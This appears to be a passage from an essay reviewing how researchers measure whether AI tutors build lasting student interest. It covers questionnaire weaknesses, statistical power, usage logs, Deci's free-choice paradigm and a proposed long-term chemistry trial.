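Unusually, the Tennessee records cover some students after they lost their tutor. Most evidence on motivation comes from questionnaires that students answer during a course or just after a session, or from logs of what they did with the tutor. Both can be good measures of how a session went, but researchers have to study students after the tutor is gone to see whether it cultivated lasting interest.

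### Questionnaires

Fan and colleagues gave students the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory once, after they had finished revising their essays. Students who have just spent three hours writing in a second language may feel good partly because they have finished. Even a sincere high rating applies only to that one essay, and only a later measurement could show whether it was the first sign of an interest in writing or a feeling that was gone by the next morning.

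A questionnaire given only once also provides no earlier measurement to compare with. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026) reports a survey of students in the humanities and social sciences on how generative AI had affected their motivation for active learning. About 65 per cent reported an increase, 22 per cent almost no change and 13 per cent a decline. Students had to remember how motivated they used to be and judge how much of the change came from AI, and people can easily get both wrong.

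Asking students the same questions before they use the tutor provides a baseline, so researchers need not rely on students' memory of how interested they were. But Bauer, Greiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Looking Beyond the Hype* that a before-and-after comparison without a control group cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other teaching or fatigue. A randomized trial can do without a baseline because the groups should start out alike on average, but then researchers cannot tell whether interest rose in one group or fell in the other. Asher and colleagues asked participants about their interest in mathematics beforehand, but afterwards asked about the session and about constraint equations, the topic of the fencing problems, so they could not calculate how much anyone's interest had changed.

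Contractor and Reyes measured enjoyment with a single rating from 0 to 10. In the October 2026 version of their paper, students who were allowed to use AI rated the task 0.58 points higher than the others, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.063). An earlier version reported a difference of 0.66. A student who hesitates between 5 and 7 may pick either, and a single question gives no way to average out that noise. If half the variance in ratings is noise, a true effect of 0.30 SD will appear as about 0.21 SD. Averaging five equally noisy questions would raise the measured effect to about 0.27 SD.

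Making a motivation scale longer does not help if its questions are about the wrong subject. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) reports interviews with students who had used a tutor for mathematical proof. Twelve said it helped them engage more deeply with the course, and one of them said "it motivates me more to do my homework". Seven said it had not much affected their enthusiasm for mathematics, and saw it mainly as a way to check answers or clear up doubts. These answers are compatible, since a student can do more homework because of a tutor without coming to like mathematics more. A questionnaire that asked only about the tutor would not have shown whether students' enthusiasm for mathematics had changed.

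Those students were also talking to people who were studying the tutor, and some may have given favorable answers to be polite. High expectations can also raise ratings. After their experiment, Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed their test scores, or would have changed them. Students who had worked without AI expected a gain of 25.5 percentage points. The measured gain a week later was 3.9 points (5.1 in the earlier version), and students who had been allowed AI guessed 3.0. Someone who expects a tool to help that much may well rate a session with it generously. Contractor and Reyes advertised "a study on learning" without mentioning AI, which probably reduced this problem, but students learned which group they were in as soon as the session began.

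Final questionnaires may also miss people who have lost interest. In the Belgian tax trial, three-quarters of the students never reached the last questionnaire, and the estimated effect on motivation was positive or negative depending on what the researchers assumed about those students. Paying participants can prevent much of this dropout. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for attending only the first session and $50 for attending both, and 97 per cent returned for the second.

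Children's answers about their own interest may be especially unreliable. *The effects of manipulating choice on children's enjoyment and performance* cites a warning from Renninger and Hidi that people may not be able to report their interest accurately, because it works partly below awareness. The paper adds that this is probably more true of children, who tend to know less about what is going on in their own minds.

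### How little a small trial can rule out

Even a good questionnaire gives a vague answer if few people complete it. Fan and colleagues' interest/enjoyment scores are a convenient example. Students with ChatGPT averaged 3.51 (SD 0.71, 35 students) and students with no support averaged 3.29 (SD 0.59, 27 students). The uncertainty in that comparison takes four steps to work out:

1. The pooled SD is √[(34 × 0.71² + 26 × 0.59²) / 60], or about 0.66.
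2. Dividing the difference between the averages by 0.66 gives an effect, d, of about 0.34.
3. The standard error of d is √[(35 + 27) / (35 × 27) + 0.34² / (2 × 62)], or about 0.26.
4. The 95 per cent interval is 0.34 ± 1.96 × 0.26, which runs from about −0.17 to 0.85.

Students revising with ChatGPT may therefore have enjoyed it slightly less than students working alone, or much more. The top of the interval is well above the 0.59 SD measured from the Verona students' ratings of their homework. Because the result is compatible with both no effect and a large gain, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that ChatGPT leaves motivation unchanged.

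Each group needs roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² students, where d is the effect size in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from a target of an 80 per cent chance of passing it. An effect of 0.34 SD therefore requires about 136 students per group. With groups of 35 and 27, the chance of detecting a real effect of that size was only about one in four.

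A baseline measurement makes a trial more precise because researchers can adjust for the differences that students brought with them. If scores before and after correlate at 0.7, the trial needs about 70 students per group instead of 136. Lasting effects are likely to be smaller than immediate ones, so they require larger trials. In Asher and colleagues' experiment, the estimated effect on interest in the topic minutes after the session was 0.24 SD, which takes about 270 people per group to detect reliably. If half of that effect faded over the following months, detecting the rest would take nearly 1,100 people per group.

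### What logs leave open

Usage logs avoid some of these problems, since everyone who uses a platform leaves a record and students don't have to judge their own motives. But a student who spends longer on a problem may be absorbed, confused or obliged to continue, and the log can look the same in each case.

In Asher and colleagues' experiment, people who got questions from a chatbot spent nearly twice as long practising as the others. Most of the extra time was built into the design, because mistakes led to further questions. The chatbot group rated the session as less draining and effortful than people who read explanations did (by 0.38 SD), so confusion probably didn't keep them practising. Researchers could not have distinguished them from people who were stuck by looking at the timings alone.

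Less time on a task is just as hard to interpret. Contractor and Reyes now classify 9 per cent of AI users as having the chatbot do the work for them, after moving many students into a new "mixed" category. The students in that 9 per cent spent about 15 per cent less time on the task than those who asked the chatbot for explanations. They looked efficient on the day, because graders rated their essays 1.5 SD above those of students without AI. That advantage was gone a week later, which suggests that they had skipped part of the learning. The group probably had only six or seven people, so the result illustrates the problem but is weak evidence.

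Researchers can sometimes use response times to identify some of the people who have given up. In their reading experiment, Liu and colleagues counted any answer within five seconds as a skipped question, because nobody could have read the passage that fast. No similar rule identifies people who are interested, since someone who takes three minutes may have been reading closely or looking at her phone.

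### Leaving people alone with an activity

In a June 2026 blog post, *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness*, Mark Carrigan finds Fan and colleagues' concept of metacognitive laziness useful but calls it "fundamentally implausible" to measure intrinsic motivation in an experiment at all. In his view, a student's engagement with a single task is a drastically reduced version of her motivation, especially when researchers designed the task and nothing real depends on it. He also thinks that claims about laziness or fading skills need studies that follow people over time.

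Most of this criticism seems right. The students in Fan and colleagues' laboratory had not chosen to write about education in 2035, and an hour of revision is a poor guide to whether a student likes writing. The complaint about stakes is weaker. Intrinsic motivation is what remains when there is no grade or reward to work for, so adding stakes would only give students other reasons to continue. An experiment instead needs a period in which people are free to stop, which psychologists have known how to arrange for more than fifty years.

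Edward Deci introduced the "free-choice" measure of motivation in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). It is the time people spend on an activity when they are alone, believe nobody is watching, have other things to do and get nothing for continuing. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes how he used it. Twenty-four students came to three sessions, on different days, to assemble three-dimensional puzzles. In the middle of the first session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The students could read magazines, carry on with the puzzles or do whatever else they liked, while a hidden observer timed how long they spent on the puzzles.

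In the second session, half the students earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third, the experimenter told them the money had run out, then left the room again. The students who had been paid spent much less of the break on puzzles than they had in the first session. The unpaid students' time fell too, but by less. Deci concluded that payment had weakened the paid students' existing interest.

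The result was only marginally significant, and Ryan and colleagues, who work in the tradition that Deci founded, say the paper would very likely not be published today. Later experiments gave the finding much stronger support. In one from 1973, researchers promised some children a "good player award" for drawing and did not mention an award to others. Days later, when all the children could choose what to do, those who had received the award spent significantly less time drawing.

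A trial of a tutor could follow the same steps, with the tutor in place of the reward. Students would use the tutor for some weeks, lose access to it, and then have time when they could choose to return to the subject. If they did more voluntary work than the comparison group, that would be evidence that the tutor had produced some lasting interest. If they did less, that would suggest they had come to see the subject as something they did with the tutor.

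Questionnaires are not a simple substitute for measuring free-choice activity. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 studies. Rewards for doing a task reduced free-choice activity by 0.40 SD but self-reported interest by only 0.15 SD. Rewards that depended on finishing the task reduced them by 0.36 and 0.17 SD. In both cases, the effect on self-reported interest was less than half as large. Positive feedback raised both measures by about 0.3 SD. This is encouraging for tutors that tell students what they have done well, although the review predates language-model tutors.

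One problem with free-choice measures is that people may continue a task because they suspect the experimenter still expects it, as Ryan and colleagues acknowledge. The results can also be hard to analyse. In *Diminished neural responses predict enhanced intrinsic motivation and sensitivity to external incentive*, 20 of 43 people spent an average of 90 per cent of their free time on word puzzles, and the other 23 spent an average of 11 per cent. Hardly anyone was close to the overall average of 48 per cent, so it would be better to count how many people went back to the puzzles.

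What a free-choice test measures also depends on what people can choose to do. *Intrinsic motivation in virtual assistant interaction for fostering spontaneous interactions* used a five-minute free-choice period and counted how often people spoke to a virtual assistant. This is a reasonable test of whether people liked the assistant. To test interest in algebra, researchers would have to give people a free-choice period with algebra available and no assistant.

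Liu and colleagues' "skip" button comes closer, because people faced the last problems without GPT-5 and could choose not to try them. But they were still doing an assigned task and had no other activity to choose. Their pay was also fixed, so skipping problems let them finish sooner for the same money. In Deci's experiment, the break lasted eight minutes whatever people did, so they gained nothing by ignoring the puzzles.

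### A study that could show cultivation

Eight minutes with a puzzle is still a long way from a lasting interest, so a convincing study would have to extend Deci's idea over months. Suppose a group of schools wants to know whether a tutor makes 15-year-olds more interested in chemistry, which becomes optional the following year. The study could run like this:

1. In September, every student answers questions about her interest in chemistry and in two other subjects, and the schools supply last year's marks.
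2. The researchers randomly assign students to do their chemistry practice with the tutor, or to do the same practice for the same length of time with prompt written feedback from another source.
3. At the end of the term, both groups lose their special form of practice and return to ordinary homework.
4. Three months later, the schools invite everyone to optional chemistry sessions, which carry no credit and take place at the same time as other activities. Students also answer the September questions again.
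5. The following year, the researchers count how many students in each group chose chemistry.

The second step is included because a tutor will probably look good compared with no feedback at all. The gap between the third and fourth steps gives any novelty effect time to fade. The enrolment count in the fifth step covers every student whose school keeps records, including those who ignored the questionnaire. Students who lost interest would therefore stay in the results, unlike in Belgium, where they dropped out of them.

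Course choice is an imperfect sign of interest. A student may take chemistry because she wants to be a doctor, or because the tutor raised her marks and the course now looks safe. Attendance at the optional sessions is a better test of whether she enjoys the subject, although she may miss one for unrelated reasons, such as having to catch a bus. If the tutor group chose chemistry more often, came to more sessions and reported more interest in chemistry but not in the other two subjects, there would be a strong case that the tutor had cultivated their interest.

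The schools also could not keep students from using AI elsewhere. Contractor and Reyes report that more than 80 per cent of Middlebury students already used AI at the time of their experiment. Many of the 15-year-olds in both groups would have a chatbot at home, so the study could only measure what this tutor added.

A trial testing whether a tutor leads more students to choose chemistry would have to be large. If 20 per cent of the comparison group chose chemistry and the tutor raised this to 25 per cent, the researchers would need about 1,100 students in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and more if they assigned whole classes. That would be expensive but not unprecedented, since the trial at 19 universities had 7,200 students. Waiting a year for the result may be the greater obstacle, because the company would probably have replaced the model behind the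 tutor by then.

### How close researchers have come

No study of a language-model tutor seems to have met all these conditions, and even delayed tests of learning are uncommon. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) classified 88 studies of conversational tutors from 2022 to August 2026 by the strongest claim about learners that each could support.

| Strongest evidence in the study | Studies |
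|---|---|
| Quality of single responses or of parts of the system | 12 |
| Quality of the teaching | 49 |
| Results on a task, or behaviour during the conversation | 17 |
| Learning gains among real students | 9 |
| Transfer to new material, or retention after a delay | 1 |

Adak and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as failure rates, because many of these papers present a new system or benchmark and were not meant to measure learning. Even among the 34 studies that report any outcome for a learner or a task, 10 measured human learning, and one of those looked at transfer or delayed retention. The classification has no category for interest. Researchers who follow up with students months later would probably also test what they remember, so studies of lasting interest are unlikely to be more common than studies of lasting knowledge.

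Contractor and Reyes come closest to meeting part of the standard, with random assignment and a second session without AI a week later. As a small test of voluntary interest, they asked students at the second session whether they had looked up anything more about their topic since the first. Only 5 per cent had, with no significant difference between the groups, and nobody reported studying it. Students who were allowed AI said they enjoyed the task more, but there is no sign that this led them to explore gene editing or carbon capture on their own. However, only about ten students in the whole experiment had looked anything up, so the researchers would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI had more than tripled the share.

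It is easier to withdraw a tutor's help within a course. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a randomized trial on persistence with 257 introductory programming students at a large European university. In the first half of each module (72 tasks across all modules), one group got feedback from a language model on errors that stopped their programs from running. The researchers withdrew the feedback in the second half (69 tasks) to see whether its effects would last. Because these were course exercises, even a lasting benefit would have shown only that students kept trying at assigned work, not that they wanted to program.

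A tutor's effects can also appear late. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) compared two tutors for programming students, one that asked Socratic questions and one that helped them improve their prompts. The two groups wrote similar prompts during the guided sessions. In a later course project with an unrestricted chatbot, students from the Socratic group more often asked questions aimed at understanding, while the others tended to use the chatbot to fix errors. But these results only describe how students used a chatbot, and they might have asked better questions without enjoying programming more.

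At least one planned study includes both a delayed test and a measure of voluntary behaviour. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) proposes a trial in one course that would compare no tutor, a tutor that withholds answers and a version that can explain them. Students would take a test without any tool two weeks after a unit, and the trial would also record how long they kept using the tutor voluntarily. That record could show whether students find a tutor worth returning to when it will not give them the answer. To learn whether students had become more interested in the course, the researchers would need to add optional work that students could do without the tutor.
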